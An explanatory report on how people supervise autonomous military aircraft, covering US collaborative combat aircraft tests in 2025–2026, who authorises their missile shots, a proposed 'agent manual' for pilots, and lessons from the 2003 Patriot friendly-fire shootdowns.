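People may also delegate more as a crisis gets worse. In *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, a player on the Chinese side of another game recalls that so many ships and aircraft had gathered that commanders could no longer follow events. The players then considered letting machines take over because people were overloaded, but that overload was not evidence that the machines were ready.

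### Why the games are not forecasts

A war game's result depends heavily on the rules its designers write. *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues, 2020) adapted a commercial board game to include jamming and both remotely operated and fully autonomous combat vehicles. Under a hypothetical rule that jamming stops a remotely operated vehicle on any die roll above 1, players would soon want full autonomy, but they might prefer to keep control if jamming stopped it only on a 6. Their choices would show how they would act if jamming really worked that way.

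Mitchell's latest game compared two possible American air forces in a war with China. Lieutenant General Jason Armagost said in January 2026 that swapping some pieces between the two forces changed the entire game, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Wargame Assessed USAF Force Mixes for a China Fight*.

Replacing the players with AI models makes a game easy to repeat, but the results still vary with the set-up. In a study by King's College London, AI players used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of games. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From*, League and Dawson (2026) put AI players in a crisis between two nuclear powers and at first got no war.

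Giving many teams the same battle and assigning the type of control at random would be a fairer way to compare cockpit and command-centre control. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes crisis games from 2023 that used random assignment to study how uncertainty about a rival's AI affects decisions. Organisers of a CCA game could count late orders, lost fighters and attacks on the wrong aircraft. They would need many games, because if teams attacked the wrong aircraft in 6 of 20 games under one arrangement and 2 of 20 under the other, the difference could easily be luck.

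## Flight tests of the uncrewed aircraft, 2025 to 2026

In August 2025, General Atomics' YFQ-42A, the prototype of the FQ-42, became the first of the US Air Force's collaborative combat aircraft to fly. Anduril's YFQ-44A followed on 31 October 2025, 556 days after the company began developing it, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *US Air Force : le drone Fury d'Anduril tire pour la première fois* (2026). By the end of 2026 both types had fired a missile, and an F-22 pilot had directed a YFQ-44A from the cockpit.

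The table covers the main tests, including one Australian flight and one by the US Navy. "Unconfirmed" marks points that lack firm information.

| Date | Aircraft | Where the supervisor was | What people ordered | What the agent decided | Open questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | A CCA of unconfirmed type | Unconfirmed; a test pilot stood ready to take over | Hold an altitude and speed inside an area on a map | Which way to turn to stay inside | How often it turned the wrong way |
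| December 2025 | MQ-28 | In an E-7A radar plane | Take off, patrol, intercept, fire | Its course to the target | How many attempts came before |
| February 2026 | YFQ-44A | Unconfirmed | Test tasks under two agents in one flight | Unconfirmed | Whether the agents behaved differently |
| July 2026 | YFQ-44A | On the ground, by one account | Attack a simulated target | How to carry out the launch | Who supplied the target's position |
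| September 2026 | MQ-20, standing in for a Navy CCA | With the mission planners | Follow a plan of tasks and times | Probably little | Whether anyone changed the plan in flight |
| October 2026 | YFQ-44A | In an F-22 | Manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks | How to carry them out | The pilot's workload and corrections |
| November 2026 | Several CCAs | Unconfirmed | Formation flying and long-range combat tactics | Unconfirmed | How often people stepped in |
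| November 2026 | YFQ-42A | Unconfirmed | Fire at a simulated target | Unconfirmed | Who authorised the shot |
| December 2026 | Two YFQ-42s and two YFQ-44s | Unconfirmed | Planned: join crewed fighters in a mock attack | No results yet | Everything about the outcome |

Most of these tests became public when the Air Force or a manufacturer announced a success, but how much a success shows about an agent depends on how many attempts it took. In five attempts, an agent that completes a task only 30 per cent of the time has an 83 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.7⁵), and one that completes it 95 per cent of the time is almost certain to. If one success is enough for an announcement, the announcement is only about 1.2 times as likely with the better agent, so it hardly helps an outsider tell the two apart.

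If the Air Force had promised beforehand to make exactly five attempts, and then reported five successes, that result would be more than 300 times as likely with an agent that succeeds 95% of the time as with one that succeeds 30% of the time (0.95⁵ ÷ 0.3⁵). The Air Force's announcement of the July missile shot does not include the number of attempts, which may have been only one.

Announcements are better evidence of what is possible. A single flight was enough to show that the F-22's cockpit, the data link and Anduril's aircraft could work together at all, which someone could reasonably have doubted before October 2026.

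### Who gave the order to fire

In July a YFQ-44A fired an AIM-120 air-to-air missile on an operator's command. According to a statement by Mark Shushnar, a vice-president at Anduril, in 45eNord.ca's *Le « drone de chasse » YFQ-44A Fury a tiré son premier missile AIM-120* (2026), the aircraft took off from Edwards Air Force Base in California, Anduril's software received a target track, and an operator told the aircraft to engage. New Atlas' *US Air Force makes its first wingman drone missile launch* (2026) places the operator on the ground. The Air Force's announcement, DVIDS's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* (2026), states that throughout the programme the decision to release a weapon "remains exclusively with a human operator".

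Directive 3000.09 allows autonomous weapons that pass a senior review, so New Atlas and La Nouvelle Tribune are wrong to explain the order by saying that American rules forbid a machine to release a weapon on its own. The restriction is a commitment by the CCA programme, and the Air Force could seek to relax it without any change in the law.

The target existed only in software, so no radar could have detected it. New Atlas's report that the YFQ-44A sought out the target by itself is therefore very unlikely to be right. Shushnar's account, in which the software received a track, makes more sense, but he did not explain where the track came from or whether the operator could check it. The operator could not have hit an airliner by mistake, and presumably knew that the target was simulated. The shot tested whether a person's order reaches a missile correctly, but the operator did not have to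 identify a real target before giving it.

The Air Force built up to the live shot in steps. In February a YFQ-44A carried an inert missile so engineers could see how the aircraft handled. They then tested the data link between aircraft and missile, using simulated launches to check that the aircraft did exactly what the operator commanded. General Dale White, who oversees the Air Force's most critical weapon programmes, said the shot confirmed that CCAs can carry out the launch sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters".

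White's phrase fits what happened in July, when an operator ordered an attack on a single target. It would equally fit the ten-minute order to attack any hostile fighter that crosses a line, although that order may make the aircraft an autonomous weapon under the directive. The Air Force would have to say whether its rule requires a decision about each target or only about each set of limits.

Anduril also called the shot a "beyond-line-of-sight" strike. For radio links, the term normally means the signal travels through a satellite or another relay, but La Nouvelle Tribune took it to mean that the target was too far away to see. If Anduril was describing the link, the order to fire depended on the kind of long-range connection that players in the Mitchell Institute's games expected China to jam.

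It is less clear who ordered the November shot. Rogoway (2026), in *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile*, reported on 30 November that a YFQ-42A had launched an AIM-120 from its internal weapons bay. The target was again digital, according to Stassis (2026), in *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*. Rogoway does not identify who authorised the release, though the programme's rule requires an operator to do so. The Air Force told him that earlier flights had checked whether the aircraft carried out "operator commands" precisely.

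The Australian test of December 2025 was closer to a real engagement because the MQ-28 destroyed an actual target drone. Three aircraft took part, each from a different airfield. A Super Hornet fighter flying in formation with the MQ-28 found and tracked the target, and the MQ-28 used the data to adjust its course. An operator in the E-7A radar plane then authorised the attack, and the MQ-28 fired and guided the missile. Colin Miller of Boeing counted four main commands from the operator: take off, patrol, commit to the interception, and arm and fire. Türkiye had fired a missile from its Kızılelma a week or two earlier.

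The E-7A operator who authorised the Australian shot relied on a Super Hornet crew to find the target. This was harmless in the test because everyone knew about the target drone. In combat, the operator would also need to know how confident the crew was and what else the contact might be, which a position on a shared display does not show.

### Directing a CCA from a fighter

The first known flight test of the kind of supervision that the Air Force plans to start with took place in early October 2026. Cristina Stassis of Military Times reports that an F-22 pilot gave high-level directives to a YFQ-44A, whose software interpreted them and carried out manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. The Experimental Operations Unit and the office that manages the F-22 took part. The Air Force says it will use the data in further software and development work.

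This flight involved one CCA, whereas Kendall's planning figure was two per fighter, so the pilot never had to choose which aircraft to help first. The report has no figures for how many directives the pilot gave, how many the software misinterpreted, or how well the pilot flew the F-22 in the meantime. The Air Force could learn how supervising a CCA affects a pilot's flying by having the same pilots fly the same mock fight with and without one.

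In February, the YFQ-44A changed agents in flight. Shephard Media's *Anduril marks new milestones with YFQ-44A flight tests* reports that the aircraft completed tests under both Hivemind and Anduril's own Lattice before it landed. This is good evidence that the common interface works, but weaker evidence about supervision. A supervisor would learn more from seeing both agents attempt the same task.

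*First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) reports that in November Hivemind flew several CCAs in formation and through tactics for fighting beyond visual range. Commanding a formation with a single order would save its supervisor time, as it did for the commanders of DARPA's swarms, but a misunderstood order would send every aircraft the wrong way.

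The US Navy's September test left much less to the software. Riley Ceder (2026), also of Military Times, reports that Navy personnel wrote a timed plan of action for an MQ-20 drone, sent it to the aircraft and watched the drone carry it out. Captain Todd Keith, the programme manager, said that connecting existing planning tools to autonomous aircraft could reduce the burden on operators. It probably would before take-off, when there is time to think. But a fixed timetable does not help the supervisor once something unplanned happens, and someone then has to rewrite it or let the agent depart from it.

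Emerald Flag, in December 2026, is the American CCAs' first exercise with a large force. Trevithick and Altman reported on 3 December that two YFQ-42s and two YFQ-44s had flown about 1,785 miles from Nevada to Florida to take part, but there were no results yet. Civil rules restrict where uncrewed aircraft may fly, and Trevithick and Altman are sure that crewed chase planes went along, so the journey does not show that CCAs can cross the country unwatched. Earlier in the year, Australia's MQ-28 had flown with an American F-15EX fighter in Valiant Shield, a large exercise in the Pacific.

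Lieutenant Colonel Bartlett said in September that Emerald Flag would be the first live run of the whole sequence for CCAs, as part of a joint attack by older and newer fighters. He expected it to be small but to help build "intangibles like trust in the CCA". TWZ's *Navy Fighter Pilots Need To Gain Trust In Pilotless Wingmen* also argues that pilots come to trust such aircraft by flying with them. Kendall put more weight on simulators, which allow far more trials. Flying adds real radio traffic, weather and risk of collision, but a week in which nothing goes wrong will raise pilots' trust whether or not the agents deserve it. It would be more useful to record each time an aircraft did something its pilot had not expected, and whether the pilot or the agent turned out to be right.

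### From pilot to supervisor in one keystroke

Major Greg Search, the test pilot whose earlier paper dealt with training agents for jets, has given the fullest public account of supervising a CCA. He was the first Air Force pilot to operate one, the YFQ-42A, and now works at the headquarters of Air Combat Command, which prepares fighter units for war. In *A Rulebook for Surprises*, Search (2026) writes that the hardest part of the tests was the moment when "in a single keystroke" he stopped being a pilot and became "something like a dog handler".

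The comparison is a good one because a handler can tell a dog to search a field and can call it back, but the dog chooses its own path. Before the keystroke, Search, a test pilot, could assume that any turn he hadn't commanded was a fault, but afterwards it might be the agent's solution to the task. His instinct was to stop whenever a machine surprised him, but this one was supposed to do things he didn't expect.

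In autumn 2025, an operator stood by to fly the jet if the agent needed overriding. On the first live flight of the mission software in a collaborative combat aircraft (CCA), the agent had to hold an altitude and a speed while deciding which way to turn to stay inside an area on a map. A person could do this easily, as could an ordinary autopilot with a preset route. The aircraft made what *Search* calls an "inappropriate turn". The operator ordered it onto a heading that the team had chosen before the flight, to lower the chance of another unexpected turn and a possible mid-air collision.

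Conditions for this takeover were close to ideal, because Search was a test pilot who expected trouble and an expert on the software was on call. The pre-planned heading also saved him time by letting him send the aircraft somewhere safe before working out why it had turned. A similar command would help the F-22 pilot, who could press one button and investigate later. The heading would have to be updated during the patrol, though, because one that was clear at take-off might point towards an enemy missile battery or a tanker an hour later.

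Search does not report how long the takeover took, what caused the turn, or whether the agent would have corrected itself. Self-correction is hard to judge after any override, because the person's command replaces whatever the agent would have done next. Pilots who override every unexpected action therefore never find out how many were sound. Engineers could check by restarting a simulation from the recorded moment and letting the agent continue, if the simulator is accurate enough.

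### A manual for supervising agents

Air Force procedures treat an unexpected action as a malfunction. Crews fix it or follow a ranked list of limits, and an aircraft that loses contact with its pilot performs a fixed series of actions that people approved beforehand. Search argues that supervisors of agents need a different starting point, because an agent can behave correctly but unexpectedly.

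In one of his examples, a patrol area loses a corner. A human pilot barely notices the change, but an agent has many new routes to choose from and may cut across instead of following the boundary because that covers more ground. The supervisor sees the aircraft leave the expected path and has to decide whether it has found a better route or misread the new boundary.

Air Combat Command has drafted three volumes of flying operations manuals for CCAs, which Search has reviewed, and Air Force headquarters is changing its general flying publications to include these aircraft. Search says operators still have no guidance on how to judge whether an agent that behaves unexpectedly is "smart or broken". He proposes a separate "agent manual" for supervising agents, which would apply to any aircraft that uses the same software. The Air Force already has similar manuals for flight testing and medical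 evacuation, which apply to crews on any aircraft.

He rejects three other solutions. Senior leaders could tell units how to use CCAs in combat, but he wants the people who fight to decide what is useful. The aircraft's manual could warn pilots to expect the unexpected, but that warning is too vague to act on. The Pentagon could amend Directive 3000.09, but limits on individual parts of a system are too detailed for a document at that level.

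The manual would rate tasks by their difficulty for the agent, so the ratings may look strange to a pilot. Someone who has supported ground troops in an F-16 for 20 years might struggle with the B-2 bomber's mission, while an agent that learned to support troops inside a rectangular area may switch to a strike mission more easily than to supporting troops inside an area of another shape. Search would therefore rate tasks such as staying within a boundary or timing a weapon's release, and compare the day's conditions with those in the agent's training.

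The supervisor's attention would also count. A pilot racing to intercept an enemy fighter might be able to send a CCA one instruction every five minutes, during which an FQ-44 flying at 250 metres per second covers 75 kilometres. Search would give a task a higher difficulty rating when the agent needs commands more often than the supervisor can provide them. He gives no formula, but a simple version would be:

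attention ratio = commands the task needs per hour ÷ commands the supervisor can give per hour

If a patrol along an awkward border needs 30 commands an hour and the pilot can give 12, the ratio is 2.5, and the agent will have to work without most of the commands it needs. A patrol over open sea that needs six commands an hour has a ratio of 0.5. By the same logic, Search says he can fly one drone at a time if he is landing it with a joystick, and "potentially hundreds" if they are patrolling fixed areas. The second figure is his estimate, and it would fall quickly if many of the drones needed help at the same time.

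The invented entries below show what such a manual might contain.

| Task | Agent's error rate in simulation | How often the supervisor can give a command | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol a rectangular area over sea | 1 in 5,000 turns | Every minute | Let surprising turns continue |
| Patrol an area with a missing corner | 1 in 100 turns | Every minute | Check each surprising turn |
| The same, during a high-speed interception | 1 in 100 turns | Every five minutes | Keep the aircraft well inside the boundary |
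| Fly within a kilometre of a crewed fighter | 1 in 2,000 turns | Every minute | Stop any surprising turn at once |

Someone would have to produce the error rates. Search suggests using simulators to map how reliable the agent is at each task, then checking whether the sensor data in training matched the quality of the data in the real mission. Showing that an agent's fault rate is below 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 manoeuvres without a fault. Testing 20 tasks in five sets of conditions each would take 300,000 manoeuvres, or 10,000 flying hours at two minutes per manoeuvre. A simulator can run that many, but any errors in the simulator will affect the ratings.

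Each update would also make the ratings out of date. Search himself points out that an agent with ten thousand years of perfect training data would still go wrong if the latest update contained a bug. His task categories could stay the same for every aircraft and supplier, which is an advantage, but testers would have to redo the ratings for each agent and version.

Search also calls for the guidance to spell out what operators are responsible for as conditions change. Such a manual could protect a supervising pilot who let a turn continue because the manual rated it as low risk. If the aircraft then hit someone, investigators would have to ask who had approved the rating and on what evidence. That would shift some of the responsibility from the pilot to the people who approved the rating, which seems fair when they had months to assess a risk the pilot had to judge in seconds.

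### Whether to stop a surprise first

One objection is that pilots intervene when something surprises them because the habit saves lives. Search's first flight supports this objection because he saw a wrong turn and overrode it. If he had spent ten seconds considering whether the turn was right, an aircraft flying at 250 metres per second would have travelled another 2.5 kilometres.

The effect could also build up over time. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger and described a "normalization of deviance". NASA's engineers had found damage to rubber seals after earlier launches and gradually came to accept it because those flights had ended safely. A squadron that learns to welcome surprising manoeuvres could make the same mistake, since each one that ends well, even by luck, makes the next seem more normal.

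Search replies that if pilots reject everything they don't understand, the Air Force will have paid for an agent and got an ordinary drone. The override calculation partly supports him, because most of an agent's surprising decisions are sound when faults are rare. Stopping first is therefore a poor rule for a whole patrol, though it is excellent in the seconds when an aircraft may hit somebody.

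The two rules can coexist if commanders decide before the flight where each applies. The supervisor would stop any unexpected action near crewed aircraft, borders or civilian traffic and investigate afterward, but over open sea, with a minute to spare, would watch and judge before intervening. Search's manual could include this distinction, because it ties approvals to risk.

I expect the trouble to come from training, though, because Search describes the change as one of culture, and people under stress tend to remember a general attitude better than its exceptions. He warns that in combat, operators without guidance will fall back on intuition. A pilot whose intuition has become "let it run" may apply it 500 metres from another aircraft. Having software enforce the minimum distance would be safer than relying on the pilot to remember the exception.

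Major General Cain Baker, who heads the US Army's aviation centre, told a conference in October 2026 that crews need to know how drones flying ahead of them will react, according to Defense Daily's *U.S. Army Aviation Center of Excellence Wants Recon Drones With Multiple Sensors*. He was talking about drones that scout for helicopters, not CCAs. His model was the crew of a scout helicopter, which knew what he needed and how to manoeuvre around a threat, and "was not calling me every two seconds". He could predict what that crew was trying to do without knowing its exact route. Search would probably accept this, since he objects to supervisors who reject an unfamiliar route to a familiar goal.

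An experiment could show how much training pilots to judge surprises weakens their habit of stopping the aircraft. Researchers could train one group to stop the aircraft whenever it does something unexpected, and another to judge each surprise on its merits. Both groups would then get the same simulated patrols, with a few dangerous faults hidden among many odd but sound manoeuvres. The group that judges should make fewer needless overrides. If it also takes several seconds longer to stop an aircraft heading for a friendly fighter, the objection holds in the most important case.

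### Too much data and too little space

Officials are fairly open about two problems that the announced successes leave unsolved. *Pilots 'Risk Drowning In Data' When Controlling Future CCA Drones* (Trevithick, 2026) quotes Lieutenant General Cropsey, who described a "massive cognitive load that is literally overwhelming the ability of our operators" at a conference on 1 December 2026, two months after the F-22 flight. He was speaking about military operators generally, so this isn't a finding from a CCA test. He then turned to CCAs and said that the Air Force would have to make a very complex battle simple for the person using the system.

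If two FQ-44s each send a report every 15 seconds, the pilot gets eight a minute. At three seconds each, reading them takes 24 seconds of every minute, or 40 per cent of the pilot's time, before the pilot makes any decisions. Baker complained of the same problem in helicopters, where pilots now have several iPads and more and more radios. He wants the drones to share information with each other and deal with routine threats without consulting the pilot every time.

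Cropsey wants the system to work like a phone, which hides complicated electronics behind an interface that anyone can use. He wants the choice of what to shoot to be "largely intuitive" in combat. This should reduce workload, but phone users rarely need to know which antenna carried a call, whereas it may matter a great deal to a pilot that two sensors disagree about whether a contact is a bomber. Hiding the disagreement makes the decision easier but less informed. Search argues that probabilities may serve the supervisor better than intuition. The display could satisfy both views by staying simple when the sensors agree and showing the uncertainty when they don't.

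The other problem is avoiding collisions. In spring 2025, Colonel Derek Brannon of the US Marine Corps said there was still a lot to learn about getting a drone to fly and work next to an F-35 with the two "not hitting each other", according to TWZ's *Making Sure Wingman Drones Don’t Hit Their Crewed Companions Still A Challenge* (2025). The Marines were experimenting with the XQ-58A Valkyrie, a different drone from the two American CCAs, which had not yet flown. Both CCAs have since flown alongside crewed fighters, as Rogoway notes, so his remark is out of date. But collisions were still a concern in autumn 2025, when Search overrode his aircraft partly to prevent one.

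The X-62A's dogfights did not test this fully, because the X-62A and the F-16 exchanged data throughout, as TWZ points out. A CCA that depends on such data would have trouble if jamming cut the link, or if a stealth fighter stopped transmitting to avoid detection. Engineers have developed systems that automatically detect and avoid other aircraft, but mostly for controlled airspace, where traffic is orderly. In a dogfight, the other aircraft may reverse its turn just as the system predicts where it will be.

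The risk of collision also limits how unpredictable a supervisor can allow an agent to be. If the F-22 pilot turns suddenly to escape a missile, the pilot needs to be confident that the FQ-44 alongside won't turn the same way. Engineers could make the agent follow simple, predictable rules near crewed aircraft and let it choose its manoeuvres more freely further away. But these rules would restrict the agent most when it is close to its supervisor, where it can be most useful as a shield or decoy.

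### The crash of April 2026

On 6 April 2026 a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off and was lost, but nobody was hurt. General Atomics attributed the crash to an error in the autopilot's calculations involving the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity, Matt Ryan reports in *YFQ-42A Back In Flight Test Program*. An autopilot needs those values to predict how the aircraft will respond when it moves the control surfaces. The company continued ground tests after the crash and resumed flying once it had changed the software and completed safety reviews. Its president, David Alexander, traced the fault to a new high-performance autopilot that the company had designed for the CCA prototype, according to Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*.

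If that explanation is right, the fault was in flight autonomy, not the agent's tactical judgement. A supervisor probably couldn't have helped, because the same autopilot would have flown any new task, and an aircraft that has just taken off has very little height in which to recover.

A software fault of this kind can be present in every aircraft with the same autopilot. If the fault took effect only with a particular load of fuel and weapons, a squadron could fly safely for months and then lose several aircraft on the first day it flew with that load. The Air Force gets some protection by buying two types with different autopilots. It ordered the FQ-42 into production about ten weeks after the crash.

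The public explanation of the crash comes from the manufacturer, which had an obvious interest in showing that it had found and fixed the cause. The explanation is plausible, and more specific than companies often give. It doesn't include the number of flights, so it doesn't establish how risky the aircraft is. One crash in 50 flights would be alarming, and one in 5,000 much less so. Nobody could easily have kept the crash quiet, whereas the wrong turn that Search corrected left no wreckage, and he described it in public almost a year later.

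## Deployed systems that already act without waiting for a person

No American CCA has fought in a war or spent years in a squadron, so evidence about long service must come from other machines. Americans for Responsible Innovation lists several weapons that for decades have been able to select and attack targets under defined conditions, including the US Army's Patriot air-defence batteries. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft, one over Kuwait and one over Iraq, killing three airmen. The F-16's automatic ground-collision avoidance system takes control from a pilot who is about to crash, and it has saved more than a dozen lives.

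### How a Patriot battery decides to fire

A Patriot battery's radar tracks objects in the air, and its computer classifies each one, for example as an aircraft or a ballistic missile. The battery needs an operator's authorisation to fire in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, traces its automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space (*Patriot Wars*, 2017). Safeguard's computer could run an engagement with almost no human input because few objects at that height could be mistaken for a missile. Patriot operates in the crowded air lower down, but its automatic mode gave operators few chances to influence a decision. The Army at first told crews not to use this mode,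 but changed its position after the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles, which arrive too fast for a person to work through each step.

In 2003 the batteries were deployed to stop ballistic missiles. They could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars, but they had no general air-defence role.

### The Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, a Patriot missile crew shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen instantly. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the RAF inquiry, the Tornado's flight path matched the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile as the aircraft began its descent. The crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol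 on their display showed an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent an identification signal, got no reply and fired.

The computer's description of an anti-radiation missile was very broad because it covered missiles from all over the world. The inquiry thought engineers should have narrowed it to fit the known threat from Iraq.

Under the identification system, called IFF for "identification friend or foe", a ground station sends a query and a friendly aircraft replies automatically. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure, that its crew didn't know about because the cockpit did not warn of every kind of failure. A reply to the battery's encrypted query would have prevented the attack. Coalition aircraft also used simpler, unencrypted codes, but nobody had loaded them into the battery's equipment. The inquiry counted this as another contributing factor,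 although the codes would have made no difference if a power failure had disabled the Tornado's whole IFF system.

The battery also lacked its communications equipment, which was still on its way from the United States, so it reached its headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation because the crew was working alone, not because the computer was acting without them. With a fuller picture of the airspace, the crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF.

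According to the RAF inquiry, the crew had about a minute to decide. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but had not focused on teaching them to recognise false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, puts the decision time at under 10 seconds. The two figures may count from different moments, such as the first appearance of the symbol and the last chance to fire. The difference matters because the crew could have called the neighbouring battery if they had a minute, but could do little in 10 seconds except decide whether to believe the display.

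*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the American investigation concluded the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules. US Central Command, which ran the war, blamed the Tornado's IFF. The British inquiry listed eight contributing factors. One was the rules, which it considered too weak to stop a crew from shooting down a friendly aircraft in self-defence.

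### The F/A-18

On 2 April 2003, two US Navy F/A-18s were returning to their carrier from near Karbala in central Iraq when two Patriot missiles destroyed the one flown by Lieutenant Nathan White. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes Central Command's findings. One Patriot battery reported an Iraqi missile to its command centre, which also recorded the track as a missile. Seconds later a second battery, nearer the front, reported a missile heading for it. Each report made the others seem more credible, and the command centre ordered a launch.

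Hawley's 2017 account differs in two ways. He says electromagnetic interference caused the radar to produce a false missile track, so there was no object where the display showed one. He also says the Patriot missile looked for a target with its own seeker and found White's jet.

He also says that the officer in charge at the command centre did not mean to fire. After the Tornado's loss, commanders had put the launchers on standby so that someone would take a second look before any launch, but they left the batteries in automatic mode. The officer told the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. The computer was already treating the track as a missile, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready.

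If Hawley is right, it's misleading to say that a person was in the loop. Someone gave the order that released the missiles, but nobody at that moment decided to attack. The Army's inquiry recommended reprimanding the officer because it judged that there was enough evidence to abort the missile after launch. Hawley thought this was unfair, and Central Command said in December 2004 that it would not discipline anyone. The case also shows that a responsibility gap can open even when investigators know who gave the order.

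An FQ-44 could fail in the same way. Suppose the F-22 pilot approves a group of targets, then orders the FQ-44 to hold fire, and ten minutes later lifts the hold to prepare for a new threat. If the old approval is still valid, the FQ-44 may attack at once. Either the display would need to warn the pilot that lifting the hold will release a weapon, or the software would have to require a new approval.

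### Rare errors among thousands of flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Secretary of Defense, judged Patriot's missile defence in the war a substantial success. Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. Eight of the engagements succeeded and the ninth probably did. But the panel also identified three shortfalls behind the friendly-fire incidents, which included an American aircraft firing on a Patriot battery.

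It found that the encrypted IFF had performed "very poorly", as it had in many exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. It also found that air-defence systems shared far less information than people assumed, so a battery could be "very much alone". The third problem was that Patriot operated largely automatically and the Army had taught operators to trust it. That approach suits a massed missile attack, but in Iraq there were about 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile.

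At that ratio, even a very accurate classifier can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose the computer mistook an aircraft for a missile once in every 1,000 flights. Over the war's 41,000 flights, it would have given 41 false warnings and nine correct ones, so 82 per cent of its warnings would have been wrong. An operator who knew only that the computer identified 99.9 per cent of aircraft correctly would trust those warnings far too much.

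A second battery's report should help, but only if it is independent of the first. A second battery that made the same mistake once in 1,000 flights, for unrelated reasons, would almost never confirm any of the 41 false alarms, but it might confirm all of them if the same interference or software flaw misled both batteries. In the F/A-18 case, the second report was wrong but increased everyone's confidence. Two FQ-44s running the same agent could mislead the F-22 pilot in the same way if both identified an airliner as a bomber. A display that shows "two aircraft agree" should therefore also show whether they used different sensors and different software.

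The panel recommended giving operators more oversight and control, which would require changes to software, displays and training. It also wanted safe return corridors for friendly aircraft. A corridor would have protected the Tornado even with a broken IFF, as long as the battery's crew and computer had the corridor's location.

### Hawley's argument

In 2004 the general in charge of the Army's air-defence school asked how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's team spent months reading the inquiries, interviewing people and watching crews train. Hawley concluded that crews nominally had control but the Army had not prepared them to use it.

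*Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) distinguishes actual oversight from oversight that exists only in theory. By their definition, a person controls a firing decision only if they make it through conscious judgement rather than by going along with the computer. Hawley and colleagues also describe a problem similar to one Bainbridge found in industrial plants, where people have to catch the mistakes of a machine that is supposed to outperform them.

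The Army had made this trap worse. Operational tests before 2003 had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it tracked, but engineers did not fully fix the problem and trainers did not teach crews about it. After the 1991 war, the Army used less experienced crews and trained them for less time. Crews learned drills for pressing buttons in the correct sequence, and the Army assessed them on how well they performed those drills. According to Hawley's 2007 report, the Army's own inquiry called Patriot "too lethal" for crews trained "to such a limited standard". In his later paper, he calls an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew "a de facto fully automated system", whatever the rules on human control.

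Hawley had warned the Army about automatic mode since 1992, which gives him credibility but also a reason to see the accidents as proof that he was right. The Army inquiry he quotes is classified, so outsiders can't check the context. But the Defense Science Board reached similar conclusions about operator control and training. Better training may not have saved either aircraft. An expert who saw a missile symbol, got no IFF reply and had ten seconds left might also have fired, though training is more likely to have helped if the crew really had a minute.

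The problem has proved hard to fix. The Army accepted that the system can be wrong, added more oversight of firing decisions and taught trainees to question the computer's classifications. In 2006 it tested new software and a larger command post meant to give crews a better picture of the airspace. Hawley reported in 2007 that errors like those of 2003 were still "all-too-frequent" during the test. Ten years later he wrote that they still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script, and that training had not become much longer.

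After the F/A-18's loss, the Air Force took the simpler approach of withdrawing the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence. This protected friendly aircraft, but a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can get permission from another headquarters, so in Hawley's view the change effectively removed Patriot from combat. No more Iraqi missiles came after it. Hawley doesn't want to ban such automation, because a person approving each shot could not cope with a massed attack, but he doubts that people can reliably supervise it at all. If he is right, an air force that relies on its pilots to catch an agent's rare mistakes is giving them a task that people do badly.

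Friendly fire has continued since. In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at US Navy fighters in the Red Sea, hitting one and missing the other. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* reports that the first clear warning from outside the ship came from a legal officer, who noticed friendly markings on what others were treating as a cruise missile. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) reports that Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15Es during Iranian attacks in March 2026. People working without much automation also shoot down friendly aircraft, so neither case is evidence against automation unless investigators can show what the software contributed.

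### A system that takes control and gives it back

Pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they have blacked out, become disoriented or are concentrating on something else. US Air Force F-16s crashed this way 34 times between 1992 and 2004, killing 24 people, according to DefenceTalk. The Air Force began fitting F-16s with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) in September 2014, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The system saved two pilots within four months, and the F-35 received it in 2019.

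The software repeatedly predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a map of the terrain. If the aircraft is about to pass the last point at which it could still recover, the system rolls it upright, pulls up and then returns control to the pilot. Ignoring the time needed to roll, the height an aircraft loses while pulling out of a dive is roughly:

height lost = (speed² ÷ upward acceleration) × (1 − cosine of the dive angle)

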